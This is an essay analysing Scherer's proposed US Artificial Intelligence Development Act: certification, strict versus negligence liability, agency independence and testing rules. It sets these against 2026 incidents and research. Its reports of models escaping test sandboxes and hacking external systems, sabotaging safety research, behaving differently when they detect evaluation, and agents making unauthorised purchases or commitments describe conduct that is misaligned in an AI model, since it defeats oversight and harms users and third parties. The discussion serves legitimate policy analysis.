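# Matthew Scherer's 2016 Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Development Act

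## The problem Scherer set out to solve

The Artificial Intelligence Development Act (AIDA) is a proposed United States federal statute on the safety of AI systems. Congress has never enacted it. (Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a later bill that was also never enacted, has the same initials but is a separate proposal.) Matthew Scherer, then an employment lawyer in Portland, Oregon, proposed AIDA in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). It would create an independent federal body, "the Agency", to certify AI systems as safe. Companies could sell a system without a certificate, but they would face a much harsher liability rule if it hurt someone.

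Scherer finished a draft of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 30 May 2015 and posted it online the next day. The *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published it in spring 2016. According to the Open Markets Institute, the think tank where he is now a fellow, he had entered private practice after several years as a judicial clerk and county prosecutor. He later told the podcast Pondering AI that he first wrote about AI "pretty much as a hobby".

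*Is the Legal World Ready for AI?* (Conn, 2016) reports that public warnings from the technology industry prompted Scherer's work. Elon Musk told an MIT audience in 2014 that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and that he was beginning to favor regulatory oversight. Bill Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak voiced similar fears early in 2015. Scherer found it striking that calls for oversight came from the industry's own leaders. He also found very little law on AI. A few states had rules for driverless cars and drones, but virtually no court had worked out who should pay when an AI system causes harm. He could not find any scholar who had asked which part of government should regulate AI.

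### The legal vocabulary

Scherer's argument uses terms from tort law, under which people who have been harmed can sue those responsible. Under the ordinary rule, negligence, the victim wins only by proving that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A shopper who slips on spilled milk has to show that a careful shop would have mopped it up in time. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. If a soda bottle bursts in a customer's hand because of a flaw in the glass, American courts generally make the bottler pay, even if its inspections were excellent.

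Several companies often contribute to one product. If their liability is joint and several, the victim can collect the full damages from any one of them, and that company must then seek the others' shares from them. This helps the victim little if every defendant is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court could award. A judgment-proof defendant also has less reason to be careful, because it cannot lose more than it has. Scherer proposes "limited" liability for certified systems, by which he means that victims could sue only for proven negligence, not that damages would be capped.

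Lawsuits address harm after it happens (*ex post*), while rules and testing apply beforehand (*ex ante*). Licensing is a strong ex ante tool because it forbids anyone to build or release a product without official permission. Certification under AIDA, an official finding that a system meets published safety standards, is milder because it is voluntary.

Scherer was worried about what the legal scholar Peter Huber in 1985 called public risk, meaning hazards that come from mass production, spread widely, and are largely outside the understanding and control of the people exposed to them. Early writers on the subject were thinking of nuclear technology, pollution and factory-made goods. Scherer expected AI to pose public risks too, and to be harder to manage than any of these.

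### Why AI looked hard to regulate

A statute about AI has to define AI. Scherer went through the definitions in the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and found none that a regulator could use. Definitions that compare machines with people keep shifting, because once a computer can do something, such as play chess, people stop treating it as a sign of intelligence. Definitions based on pursuing goals replace the vague word "intelligence" with the equally vague "goal". If having a goal implies an intention, the regulator has to settle a metaphysical question; if not, even a simple stamping machine has a goal. A definition based on "acting rationally" would cover harmless video-game opponents but miss an erratic program that is dangerous because nobody can predict it. Scherer openly gave up on finding a better definition and, for the purposes of the article, used one he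 called "blissfully circular", in which AI means machines that can do tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them.

John Danaher, a legal academic who discussed the draft in two blog posts in 2015, doubted that the difficulty of defining AI was so serious. In the first post, carried by the technology-ethics institute IEET, he pointed out that governments regulate energy, medicine and transport, which are all vague categories. He would put a loose, over-inclusive definition in the statute and let the regulator decide what deserves scrutiny.

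Legislators have since used wording close to the goal-based definition Scherer thought unhelpful. Colorado's AI Act, as quoted in slides for a Colorado General Assembly task force, covers any machine-based system that, "for any explicit or implicit objective", infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 law review article, still opens by observing that governments are trying to regulate AI and few can define it. The difficulty is real, but it hasn't prevented legislation. It would matter more under AIDA than under most statutes, because any system that met the definition and lacked a certificate would carry strict liability from the day it went on sale.

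Some machines also produce results their makers did not expect. Scherer's main example is C-Path, a machine-learning program that judges the outlook of cancer patients from tissue samples. Pathologists suspected that the stroma, the supportive tissue around a tumour, might provide useful information beyond that from the tumour cells. In a large breast cancer study, C-Path found that the stroma was the better predictor, contrary to prevailing medical opinion.

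Defendants are ordinarily liable only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. A later event, called a superseding cause, can also break the causal link between a careless act and an injury. The behaviour of a learning system depends partly on what it encounters after it leaves its makers, which they can neither control nor predict. A court might treat that experience as a superseding cause and leave the victim without compensation. Scherer noted that unexpected solutions are much of what makes these systems worth buying, so designers intend them to behave in unforeseeable ways even though they can't foresee any particular instance.

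C-Path is a mild example for such a serious point. It injured nobody, and it surprised its makers in a study, while doing the job it was built for, before anyone had to consider what it might learn in use. Scherer conceded that surprises had so far been narrow (a chess program may find a strange move, but it goes on playing chess), and his argument depended on more versatile systems to come. Danaher thought the law could close the gap with existing tools, including strict liability. AIDA would impose strict liability, but only for uncertified systems. Someone injured by a certified system would still have to prove negligence.

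Scherer treated control as a separate problem and distinguished two ways of losing it. A loss of local control happens when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and a loss of general control happens when no human can. The cause might be a corrupted file, a security breach, or the speed of the system, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting trading programs did great economic damage in a very short time. It might also be a design choice, with no malfunction at all. Russell and Norvig imagine a system whose objective is to minimise human suffering, and for which the optimal decision is to end the human race. Scherer thought that even a loss of general control need not be a disaster if the system's objectives matched the public's, but he expected that match to be very hard to secure. If systems that could escape all human control proved possible, someone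 would have to act before they caused harm.

But the way people build AI makes ex ante action difficult. Scherer described AI development with four adjectives, including *discreet* and *diffuse*. It can be discreet because it needs little visible infrastructure, and a person can write code in a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. It can be diffuse because contributors can be scattered across the world. Scherer found that on a single day in April 2015, nine users made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. Some listed locations in Switzerland, France, the United States and India on their profiles, and others listed none.

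*Discrete* (as opposed to *discreet*) means that different people design the parts of a system at different times without coordinating, and somebody else later puts them together. The result can be *opaque*, because companies keep their code secret and outsiders may be unable to reverse-engineer it. Mechanics understand how a car's roughly 30,000 parts fit together, but Scherer doubted that anyone downstream of an AI developer would understand an AI system that well.

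Regulators of nuclear plants and chemical works knew who ran each site and where it was. They might not know who is developing an AI system or where, and a firm that disliked the rules could move its programmers abroad. The same features of AI development also hinder lawsuits. A component's designer may have finished work years before anyone conceived of the system that caused the harm, so a court may hesitate to hold the designer responsible.

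### Which institution should do what

Scherer's answer starts from institutional competence, an older idea in American legal theory that deciding which body is fit to make which decisions should come before deciding what the rules should be.

Legislatures have the best claim to speak for the public, so Scherer left value judgements to them, such as how much public risk is acceptable and whether some police and military functions should always stay with humans. They are poor at technical detail, but they can delegate it. Few members sit on the relevant committee, and those who do have little time for its work. In 2012 the Democrats' campaign committee advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls.

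Agencies can hire specialists, keep them on one subject for years, investigate on their own initiative, and set standards before anyone gets hurt. Courts can't act until someone sues. They are very good at establishing what happened in a single case, because the parties can force each other to hand over documents and testimony, but they are bad at judging a technology as a whole. Lawyers bring the cases that pay, which may mean self-driving cars even if some less visible system is more dangerous. Either side can find an expert to support nearly any position, and people the technology has helped never appear in court. Scherer also took from Huber the claim that judges and juries overrate new hazards and underrate familiar ones.

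AIDA would therefore have Congress set the law's purposes, the Agency write the detailed rules and judge whether particular systems are safe, and the courts decide individual claims and divide responsibility among the parties.

Scherer knew that expertise was the Agency's weak point. When a technology is young, he wrote, the only people who understand its risks may be the ones developing it, and private firms will outbid a regulator for them. The dominant approach to AI research had changed repeatedly in six decades, so experts in one generation of systems might misjudge the next. He wondered whether even a seasoned specialist in computer vision could assess a language system. Federal rulemaking is also slow, and a rule may arrive after the product has caused harm or become obsolete. His case for an agency is comparative. It wins on expertise "more or less by default" because legislators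 and judges know less.

Later work supports that reservation. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) describe a "technical deficit" in both regulators and legislatures, neither of which can quickly turn legal requirements into technical ones. They add that relying on industry for the standards instead creates a democratic deficit, because private companies then make value choices that belong to the public.

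### Is there anybody to regulate?

All of this assumes that the Agency and the courts can find the developers. In his second post, *Is Anyone Competent to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, Danaher (2015) called it ironic that Scherer had described scattered, hard-to-find developers so well and then proposed a scheme that didn't seem to account for them. Danaher guessed that joint and several liability was supposed to help by giving everyone in the chain a reason to want certification. But he argued that this works only on people who intend to make something like a consumer product, and a loose network of developers may have other aims.

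Scherer accepted that AI could be made in a garage, but he thought the important advances would probably come from large, visible companies. Google had just paid $500 million for the British laboratory DeepMind, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics firms it bought in 2013 and 2014, and IBM, Facebook and Microsoft had big projects of their own. If computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only bodies able to build strong AI for many years. By the figures in his footnotes, it would have taken about 30 of the fastest supercomputers of the day, or 20 million laptops, to match the estimated processing power of a human brain.

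Scherer was right that computing power would be crucial. The largest site in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the industry research group Epoch AI, is the New Carlisle complex, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. In November 2026 its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego. SpaceX's Colossus 2 came next at about 946. Epoch AI warns that these are estimates and that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. But the largest sites are not discreet, and Epoch AI locates them using satellite images, building permits and other sources.

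Ownership of computing power is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. A regulator who lost track of them could therefore ask the cloud companies. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, which leaves a lot of capacity for others. Given who owns the chips, much of that capacity must also be held by large, identifiable firms.

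The article does not consider a company that trains a large model at great expense and then lets anyone download it. Developers of these "open-weight" models publish the parameters, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only about four months on average on Epoch AI's general index of capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove the safeguards.

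Danaher's objection now applies mainly to the people who modify AI models, rather than to the companies that train the largest ones. Those companies are easy to find, even if some, like China's DeepSeek, are largely beyond the reach of an American statute. The people who modify downloaded copies are as dispersed as scikit-learn's contributors were in 2015, and they start with far more powerful software. His point about consumer products also applies to them with some force. A person who strips the safeguards from a free model to break into other people's computers has nothing to sell and no use for a certificate, and quite likely couldn't be made to pay damages.

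## How the agency would certify an AI system

A company that wanted a certificate would submit its system to the Agency, which would work towards the purposes Congress had set out in AIDA. Scherer's stated purposes were that AI should be safe, secure, under human control, and aligned with human interests. The statute would encourage systems with these features and discourage those without them.

The Agency would have a Board of Governors, which would make the rules and hold public hearings on them, and a certification staff, which would decide whether particular systems meet them. Scherer wanted both to include people with training or experience in AI. He also wanted the staff's mix of specialists to follow prevailing research trends.

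The Board's most important decision would be how to define AI. Scherer gave it the job mainly because he thought Congress and the courts would do it worse, and he would have the Board revisit the definition periodically. Because the definition also determines the Agency's jurisdiction, he required Congress to ratify it. This is a sensible check on an agency that might otherwise expand its own power, but it is slow because each revision would have to wait for Congress. For its other rules, the Board would only have to publish a draft several months before voting and take public comments.

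### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Scherer wanted the Agency to be independent so that electoral politics would not affect decisions about the safety of particular systems. The executive branch would appoint the Board's members, with the legislature's approval. He did not specify who could dismiss them. In 2016 the president usually needed a reason, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance, to dismiss a member of this kind of body. The Supreme Court had allowed this restriction since *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

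The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and she sued. The justices held, six to three, that Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing FTC commissioners at will, because the Commission wields executive power and the Constitution gives all of that power to the president. The Court declined to say where executive power ends, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the powers that the Court counted as executive: issuing binding regulations, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court.

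AIDA's Board would very probably fall under the ruling because it would write binding regulations, and a company that failed to get a certificate would face a harsher rule in court. These powers weaken the argument its defenders could make, that a voluntary certificate forces nobody to do anything. On the same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency would lack. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), his examples were certain courts and the Federal Reserve, not ordinary regulators such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

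Congress could still make it harder for a president to control the Board. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum rules, and supermajority votes that would require the agreement of at least one member from the minority party. Such rules can stop a president's allies from pushing a decision through, but they can also leave an agency unable to act, and they would not stop the president from dismissing a governor. The Court left open whether a president may directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom an agency's leaders appoint, and the ruling's effect on ordinary civil servants is also unsettled. The certification staff might therefore keep more protection from dismissal than the Board. That would preserve part of what Scherer wanted, since the staff would judge the individual systems, but they would apply standards written by people the president could replace.

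### Testing before the application

A developer would have to test a system before applying for a certificate. Uncertified systems would ordinarily carry strict liability, but Scherer exempted testing if the developer followed the Agency's rules. Those rules would keep the tests in a closed environment. They might forbid testing on networked computers, on robots or other machines that can handle physical objects (including anything with access to a 3-D printer), or on systems above a certain level of computing power.

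OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 two of its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether the exemption would have protected OpenAI depends on how the Agency had worded its rule. If the rule banned networked computers outright, the escape would be good evidence of a breach, because a model can't reach the internet from a computer with no network connection. OpenAI would then lose the exemption. If the rule required only careful isolation, OpenAI could reply that it had tried to isolate the models carefully, and Hugging Face would have to prove negligence.

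SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reports that one of the two models was unreleased, which raises another difficulty. In one passage Scherer applies strict liability to uncertified programs "offered for commercial sale or use", and in another to any company that develops or operates uncertified AI. On the narrower reading, a laboratory might escape strict liability for its most capable model while keeping it in-house, even if the model was tested carelessly.

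The strict version of the rule would also make some tests less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the models it tests access to the open internet and switches off some safety filters to learn what an attacker could do with them. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work about two months later, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

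Scherer's proposed Act would let the agency's Board amend the testing rules with immediate effect, then take public comments and vote on whether to ratify the change. He was right to make this exception to the normal pace of federal rulemaking.

Lawmakers have since adopted thresholds for the computation used to train a model, which they use to decide which developers owe extra duties. The EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion). California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for "frontier" models at 10²⁶, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Scherer instead suggested limiting the computing power of the system being tested, so that nothing very powerful could affect the outside world.

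A low limit on computing power in testing, like the one Scherer gave as an example, would now prevent developers of the largest models from applying for certification. Those models need servers full of specialised chips merely to run, and every application would have to include results from tests that followed the rules. The Agency could have raised the threshold or left it out. But the example rests on the assumption that a developer can learn what it needs to know from a small, sealed-off version of the system, which is often false for large models.

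### What the applicant would hand over

Scherer wanted applicants to disclose all technical information about the product. This would include the complete source code, a description of every hardware and software environment in which the developer had tested the system, the results of those tests, and anything else relevant to safety.

The Agency would learn much less from the source code of a trained neural network than from that of a program whose rules a person had written out. A network's code mainly describes how to train and run it, while its behaviour depends on its parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. An examiner could read every line of the code and still not know whether the model would help someone build a weapon. The catch-all item in Scherer's list is broad enough to cover the parameters and the training data, so the Agency could ask for them without a new statute.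 It would then need the tools and staff to make sense of them.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators need "white-box" access, meaning they can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Apollo expects that without this access, governments may soon struggle to make or check rigorous claims about loss of control. As an outside evaluator, Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but the evidence on how models behave in tests gives its argument considerable support.

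### The Agency's own tests

Once it had the disclosures, the certification staff would run tests of its own and compare the system with standards that the Board had published. Scherer suggested that the standards might cover the risk of physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals, and mechanisms for ensuring human control. (Danaher, whose second post IEET also carried, understood from the draft that the Agency would write no detailed standards. In the published article it must.)

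Governments have since gained part of the ability this requires. UK AISI, founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems in fields that include hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also tests for something close to Scherer's "goal alignment". In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. In later testing, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem.

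An agency that can produce comparisons like these is far more capable than any Scherer could count on in 2016. But UK AISI cautions that it tests only a limited number of scenarios and that the models may detect that they are being tested.

That second problem has grown. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical study behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation.

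A model's reasoning about whether it is in a test may not change its behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests at OpenAI and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

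A quick experiment published eight days later got a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, and the added line both announces the test and hints at what it measures, so the result may conflict with OpenAI's less than it first appears to.

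Either pattern would be a problem for the Agency. It might refuse a certificate to a system that behaves well in real use, or grant one to a system that behaves well only when it recognises an examination. Scherer wanted the standards public so that applicants would know what to expect. A model trained on public documents could also learn what to expect from them, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that this knowledge would matter.

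Examiners can't count on a model to say when it suspects a test either. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the AI policy think tank IAPS. Access to a model's internal states helps examiners detect these suspicions. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A certifier would need that estimate, and AIDA's disclosure rule would at least entitle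 the Agency to ask for it.

### Can anyone certify the unforeseeable?

In 2015, before there were any such measurements, Danaher had already asked how an agency's staff could be well placed to call an AI system safe if it acts in ways its own designers did not plan or anticipate. He thought AIDA would probably be better than nothing, but doubted that people who regard AI as a threat to human existence would see much value in it.

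Regulators approve drugs knowing that rare side effects may appear only after millions of people have taken them. This is tolerable because the approval covers particular uses and somebody keeps watching afterwards. Scherer's scheme has a version of both safeguards. Danaher would be right, and nobody should issue a certificate, if it were a guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

The Agency could limit a certificate to certain settings, or make it conditional on certain safety procedures. Such limits work best for products with a narrow purpose. A certificate for a driving system could specify motorways in dry weather, and an examiner could test those conditions thoroughly. A general-purpose model is harder to confine, because the same system drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions, often for the same customer. The Agency could certify it for one of these uses, but the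 maker would then have to prevent customers from using it for the others or accept that the certificate didn't cover much of the product's use.

Scherer's proposal is weaker on monitoring systems after certification. Whenever someone won a negligence suit over the design of a certified system, the Agency would have to publish a report like those the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) writes after air accidents. The NTSB starts investigating when a plane crashes, whereas the Agency would have to report only after a victim had sued and won, which can take years, and a company could avoid a report by settling out of court. Scherer also did not describe a procedure for withdrawing a certificate from a system that turned out to be dangerous. The Agency could probably create one under its general power to design the certification process, though a power this important belongs in the statute.

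The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends relying less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring, incident response and repeated authorisation. One of its reasons is that Mythos Preview privately considered that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, and more often in scenarios such as resisting shutdown, where examiners most need reliable results. AIDA could accommodate much of this if certificates expired after a few months and renewal depended on the system's record in use. That would meet Danaher's objection better than a report after a lawsuit, because the Agency would no longer have to foresee everything when it first certified a system.

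### New versions, new uses and old programs

Scherer expected software to change, so he proposed a shorter procedure for new versions of certified systems, perhaps modelled on the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for generic drugs. He also proposed a fast track for makers who wanted a certified system approved for another use, and gave the example of moving from self-driving road vehicles to self-flying aircraft.

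The comparison with generic drugs doesn't fit AI very well. The maker of a generic shows that it is equivalent to a drug the FDA has already approved, while the maker of a new AI model usually hopes it will behave differently from the last one. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, successive versions from one company, responded quite differently to the same line of text in peralice's experiment. A short review might be enough for a bug fix or a new interface, but the Agency would have to repeat most of its tests for a newly trained model, and companies release such models every few months.

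Scherer wanted the product that reached the user to be the one the Agency had examined. Under his suggested rules, a maker would lose its liability protection if it sold a certified system to a distributor or retailer without a licence forbidding them to modify it. Businesses now buy AI models largely to adapt them. They "fine-tune" a model by training it further on their own data, write standing instructions for it, and connect it to their email or payment systems. If all of these changes counted as modification, few resellers could offer a certified model that anyone wanted to buy. But ignoring them all would make the certificate a poor guide to the safety of the product in use, since a model that can send payments can do harm that the same model could not do in a chat window. The Agency would have to certify a model along with a list of permitted changes, which its proposed power to attach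 conditions seems to allow.

AIDA would presumptively exempt programs already in commercial operation twelve months before enactment from the whole scheme, to avoid upsetting the expectations of businesses and customers. If Congress enacted AIDA in December 2026, the exemption would cover Claude Opus 4.1, one of the four models in the sabotage study by Souly and colleagues, but not Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

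Scherer did not say whether an exempt program would stay exempt after an update. A lasting exemption would let a company replace the model inside an old product and keep it on the market under the same name, but an exemption that ended with an update would be nearly worthless for products updated every month. The Agency could still examine an older program that seemed to endanger the public, through a separate review procedure that Scherer left it to design.

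## How the two liability rules would work

A certificate would change what a victim has to prove in court. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI's safeguards against unapproved purchases had failed. Haykel (2025) uses the incident in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* to show that AI agents can cause harm even when nobody was grossly careless.

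Under AIDA, the reporter would have had to prove negligence in the design, manufacture or operation of Operator only if it held a certificate.

### Certified systems

For certified systems, courts would apply the ordinary law of negligence, including its rules for dividing responsibility among several defendants. Under that law, a company can be negligent even if it follows industry custom. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already influence negligence cases for the same reason. The Agency's standards would presumably have more influence, so meeting them would give a developer good evidence of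 care and make negligence harder for victims to prove.

If a victim won a lawsuit and nobody could pay the damages, the Agency would cover the shortfall from a fund financed by its fees or by Congress. Scherer's wording would allow this only if every private company involved in developing or operating the system were insolvent. Suppose a negligent developer has gone bankrupt, but the hospital that used its system was careful and is still solvent. The hospital would owe nothing, yet its solvency would prevent the victim from collecting from the fund. Scherer can hardly have intended this, and Congress could fix it by counting only the companies that a court holds liable.

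The fund would help only people injured by certified systems, and only after they won a negligence suit. It is therefore not no-fault compensation, which pays victims regardless of who was to blame. If the suit concerned the system's design, the Agency would also have to publish its report on what went wrong.

### Uncertified systems

Companies that develop, sell or operate an uncertified system would be strictly liable for the harm it causes, and their liability would be joint and several.

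Scherer compares this to the "common enterprise" theory that the law professor David Vladeck proposed for driverless cars. He avoids the term because courts usually reserve it for companies that share managers, offices or money, while the designers of an AI system's parts may never have dealt with each other. Under the rule, the victim does not have to work out which of a dozen companies made the mistake. But a small supplier that contributed one component could owe the full damages, and would bear the loss itself if the other companies were insolvent.

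Scherer wanted distributors and operators to examine an uncertified system's safety carefully before distributing or using it. But a hospital has little ability to inspect a neural network, and would more likely ask to see the certificate.

### Finding where the product changed

Scherer thought it almost certain that the parties in many cases would dispute whether the product was still the one the Agency had certified. The judge would settle this at a pre-trial hearing. If the product had changed, the judge would also decide at what point it first departed from the certified version. Companies before that point would still be liable only for negligence, while those after it would face strict liability.

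Suppose a developer obtains a certificate for a model that answers questions about personal finance. A second company, the modifier, retrains the model to move money between accounts, and a third sells the result to the public. It then loses $200,000 of a customer's savings. The judge finds that the product departed from the certified version when the modifier retrained it. The customer can collect the full $200,000 from either the modifier or the seller without proving carelessness, but can recover from the developer only by proving negligence. (This assumes that the developer's licence forbade the change, as the Agency's rules might require.)

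The hearing would establish who changed the product, but not whether the change caused the harm. If the modifier had changed only the colour of the screen, and the money went astray because of a flaw in the original model, the modifier and the seller would still be strictly liable and the developer would not. The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) handles this better, because a substantial modification protects the original developer from strict liability only if it was the sole cause of the harm.

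A system that keeps learning in use may also come to differ from the certified version without any company deliberately modifying it. Scherer's text doesn't settle who would then lose protection, but courts could at least use detailed logs to establish what happened. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts use records of an agent's interactions to find where it departed from what the user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A court could use the log to find when the agent committed him to pay without asking.

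Scherer's proposal makes strict liability depend on certification and includes both joint liability and contribution between defendants. Yao is therefore unfair to cite Scherer for the view that the company that built an AI system should be strictly liable because the system's outputs are products, and to complain that such accounts neglect joint liability and contribution.

### What a certificate is worth

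The figures below are invented. Suppose a company's system causes $10 million of harm in an average year, and victims could prove negligence for 30% of it. The company would pay $10 million a year without a certificate and $3 million with one. It therefore saves $7 million, and should apply if certification costs less than that, counting the delay and any changes the Agency demands. (This ignores legal fees and assumes that every victim sues.)

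The victims bear the $7 million that the company saves. They may be worse off financially even if certification makes the system much safer. If the Agency's tests led the company to cut the harm to $4 million a year, victims would recover $1.2 million and bear $2.8 million, whereas under strict liability they would recover everything. Society would still be better off as long as certification cost less than the $6 million of harm it prevented, and preventing a death is better than compensating the family afterward. But the case for the certified track depends on the Agency's tests preventing harm.

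Now suppose the danger is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion. The average loss is $100 million a year, so a company able to pay in full would save an average of $70 million a year by getting a certificate. A company with $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected bill is only $5 million a year without a certificate and $1.5 million with one, a saving of $3.5 million.

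| Invented case | Expected yearly bill, uncertified | Expected yearly bill, certified | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m average harm, company can pay in full | $10m | $3m | $7m |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of $100bn harm, company can pay in full | $100m | $30m | $70m |
| Same risk, company has $5bn | $5m | $1.5m | $3.5m |
| Same risk, company has $5bn and $20bn of insurance | $25m | $7.5m | $17.5m |

If certification cost $5 million a year, the maker of the ordinary product would apply, but the company that has $5 billion and might cause a catastrophe would not, so AIDA's incentive to certify is weakest for the systems that could do the most harm.

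Economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses judgment-proof injurers. Negligence can work better than strict liability for them, because an injurer that takes proper care escapes liability. Suppose the company with $5 billion could halve the risk of disaster by spending $4 million a year. Under strict liability, this would reduce its expected liability by only $2.5 million, so it wouldn't spend the money. Under a negligence rule that courts applied perfectly, the same precaution would save it the whole $5 million. But if victims could prove carelessness only 30% of the time, the saving would fall to $1.5 million, and the company would again not take the precaution.

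The compensation fund makes the problem worse for the Agency. If this company held a certificate and victims proved negligence after the disaster, the fund could owe them $95 billion. The expected cost is $28.5 million a year for this company alone. A certificate saves the company only $3.5 million, so it would not apply if the Agency charged a fee that covered the risk. Taxpayers would therefore have to subsidise the fund.

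### Can the scheme reach enough money?

Joint and several liability would let victims pursue richer companies in the chain, as plaintiffs already try to do. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used the Character.AI chatbot. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on the mother's side, the judge kept the start-up's two founders in the case and accepted that the complaint sufficiently alleged significant help from Google. Google can pay judgments that would ruin most start-ups. But AIDA's joint liability covers only those who develop, distribute, sell or operate an uncertified system, so it might not reach an investor or a cloud company that only rents out computers. A laboratory that sells its own model directly may also have no richer partner to sue.

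Compulsory insurance would help more. Scherer listed it among the alternatives to AIDA, with approved insurers pricing the risk. In the invented example, $20 billion of cover raises the value of a certificate from $3.5 million to $17.5 million a year, if premiums reflect the risk and the difference in liability. This is still only a quarter of what the certificate would be worth to a company that could pay in full. The nuclear industry has the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps its liability for an accident at the most insurance it can obtain, but, as Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap doesn't limit how severe an accident can be.

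Scherer conceded that if AI truly poses a catastrophic risk, it might need a regime like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which nobody may sell a drug without approval. He was right, because AIDA's liability rules are much better suited to harms that a company can afford to pay for. Courts would also struggle to intervene in advance. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubt that anyone could sue to stop an AI catastrophe before it happened.

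### Would companies really have a choice?

Scherer called AIDA a "middle course" because companies could still sell systems that the Agency had not certified. Makers of products that do little harm could realistically skip certification. If a program that recommends songs did $10,000 of harm a year, a certificate would save its maker at most $10,000 a year, and few makers would go through government testing to save that much.

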